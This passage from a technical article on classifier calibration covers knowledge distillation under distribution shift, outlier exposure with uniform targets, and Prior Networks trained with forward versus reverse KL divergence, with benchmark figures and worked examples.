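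The students were also more accurate on artificially corrupted images. On CIFAR-100 images with the heaviest fog, the student of ConvNeXt-L classified 64.85% correctly, against 46.90% for a baseline trained without a teacher. With the strongest random noise, the figures were only 9.27% and 6.06%. The paper describes the baseline as trained with mixup in one place and without it in another, so it is unclear how much of the gain is due to distillation. It gives no calibration errors for the corrupted images.

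#### When the teacher relies on a misleading feature

Some shifts change the relation between the input and the class, and distillation then teaches the student the teacher's mistake. *ShiftKD* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) includes coloured digits in two classes in its benchmark. The colour agrees with the label for 80% of the digits in one training set and 90% in the other, but for only 10% in the test set. A model that uses only the colour and is trained on equal numbers of digits from both sets is calibrated on the training data at a confidence of 0.85. On the test set it is right 10% of the time, so it is overconfident by 0.75. Softening its predictions could not fix this, because a two-class model's confidence cannot fall below 0.5.

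The benchmark compares more than 30 methods, including distillation losses and data augmentation, on five datasets. On the coloured digits, the teacher's accuracy was 11.93%, an ordinary student's 11.01% and a distilled student's 12.86%, so all three evidently relied on the colour. Across all five datasets, the teacher averaged 57.8%, the ordinary student 53.8% and the distilled student 56.3%. Distillation closed more than half of the average gap between student and teacher but did not overcome the teacher's weaknesses. In a separate test, teachers trained to ignore unstable features such as colour raised student accuracy on the digits only from 10.28% to 11.38%.

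In the same benchmark, mixup raised average accuracy only slightly, from 56.3% to 56.5%. Automatically chosen alterations such as rotations and colour changes raised it to 57.3%, while adding random noise lowered it to 45.0%. The paper's text describes a strong tendency for more accurate students to have a lower ECE, but the caption of the corresponding figure describes the correlation as weak. The benchmark therefore doesn't clearly show whether students that are more accurate under shift are also better calibrated.

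### Uniform targets for outliers

Developers can also train a model directly to be uncertain on unfamiliar inputs. In outlier exposure, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced, the training set includes pictures that belong to none of the classes, and their target is the uniform distribution u. Lee and Cheon give the loss as

H(t, q_familiar) + λ · H(u, q_outlier)

where t is the usual hard label and λ sets the weight of the outliers. The second term equals KL(u || q) plus the constant log K, so it is a forward KL with a soft target. It pushes hardest on the most confident outputs, which need the correction most, whereas the reverse direction, KL(q || u), would hardly affect them.

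Label smoothing adds the same KL(u || q) term to the loss on familiar inputs, which Lee and Cheon use to explain its effect on outlier detection. Outlier exposure pulls the model's predictions towards the uniform distribution only on outliers, while smoothing does so on familiar images too, which makes outliers and familiar images harder to tell apart.

Outlier exposure made their classifiers slightly worse on familiar data, but distilling the result into a new student reversed this. All figures are percentages:

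| Model | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE | House numbers accuracy | House numbers ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.12 | 3.85 | 76.63 | 12.06 | 97.02 | 2.38 |
| After outlier exposure | 94.74 | 4.07 | 75.58 | 14.79 | 96.82 | 2.65 |
| Student of the exposed model | 95.10 | 3.49 | 76.80 | 10.61 | 97.17 | 2.28 |

No set of outliers can cover every input a model may receive, and the loss does not guarantee low confidence on unfamiliar inputs that resemble none of them. A uniform target also suits only inputs that belong to no class. For example, a photo of a dog taken with a new camera still belongs to the dog class, and a model that outputs the uniform distribution for it discards a prediction that may be right.

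### Prior Networks and the direction of the divergence

A flat output can mean that an input is ambiguous or that it is unfamiliar, and softmax probabilities do not distinguish the two. An ensemble's average has the same limitation. Two members that both give (0.5, 0.5) have the same average as two that give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), and that average has an entropy of 0.693. In the second case, 0.368 of the entropy is the members' average KL divergence from their mean, which measures their disagreement. A student that learns the average by forward KL never receives this part separately, because it does not depend on the student and so drops out of the gradient.

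Andrey Malinin and Mark Gales proposed Prior Networks in 2018 to distinguish ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones. The network outputs a Dirichlet distribution over all possible sets of class probabilities, instead of a single set. The distribution has one positive parameter per class, a_k = exp(z_k), and their sum is a_0. The average probability of class k is a_k / a_0, which is the ordinary softmax output. The sum a_0 measures how concentrated the distribution is, so a large a_0 means high confidence in the class probabilities, even if they are nearly equal. Softmax discards a_0, because adding the same number to every logit changes a_0 but not the probabilities. The energy used by one of the calibration methods above is −log a_0.

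The developer chooses a target Dirichlet for each training input. With three classes, a familiar picture labelled "dog" might have the target (101, 1, 1), which is concentrated where the probability of "dog" is close to 1. An outlier has the target (1, 1, 1), which makes every set of probabilities equally likely. Malinin and Gales first trained the network with the forward KL between the target Dirichlet and the network's own, and later argued for the reverse KL.

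The reason is the one that separates the two directions whenever a single output must serve several targets. Suppose 70% of the labels for pictures like the dog picture are "dog", 20% are "cat" and 10% are "deer". The network then has three sharply peaked targets for the same input. Reverse KL leads to their normalised geometric mean, weighted by how often each occurs. The geometric mean of Dirichlets is another Dirichlet, whose parameters are the weighted average of theirs:

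0.7 · (101, 1, 1) + 0.2 · (1, 101, 1) + 0.1 · (1, 1, 101) = (71, 21, 11)

Its average probabilities are (0.69, 0.20, 0.11), close to the label frequencies, and its sum is 103, the same as for an unambiguous picture. This output therefore indicates that the input is familiar but its label is uncertain.

Minimizing forward KL pulls the fitted Dirichlet toward the arithmetic mean of the three targets, which has three separate peaks. A single Dirichlet cannot reproduce that shape, so the best fit spreads out to cover all three peaks, with parameters of about (0.40, 0.21, 0.19).

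| Input and training loss | Parameters | Average probabilities | Sum a_0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous dog picture, reverse KL | (71, 21, 11) | (0.69, 0.20, 0.11) | 103 |
| Ambiguous dog picture, forward KL | (0.40, 0.21, 0.19) | (0.51, 0.26, 0.24) | 0.79 |
| Outlier, either direction | (1, 1, 1) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 3 |

With forward KL, the ambiguous picture has an even smaller a_0 than an outlier, so a system that used a_0 to detect unfamiliar inputs would reject the ambiguous picture. The average probabilities also no longer match the label frequencies. If every picture had only one possible label, the network could match each target exactly, and forward and reverse KL would give the same result.

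Reverse KL is the better choice here because the target is a distribution over probabilities. Forward KL remains the right loss for an ordinary softmax classifier trained on the same labels. A Prior Network trained with reverse KL still needs outliers in its training data, because if it trains only on familiar pictures, it has no targets for lowering a_0 on anything else.
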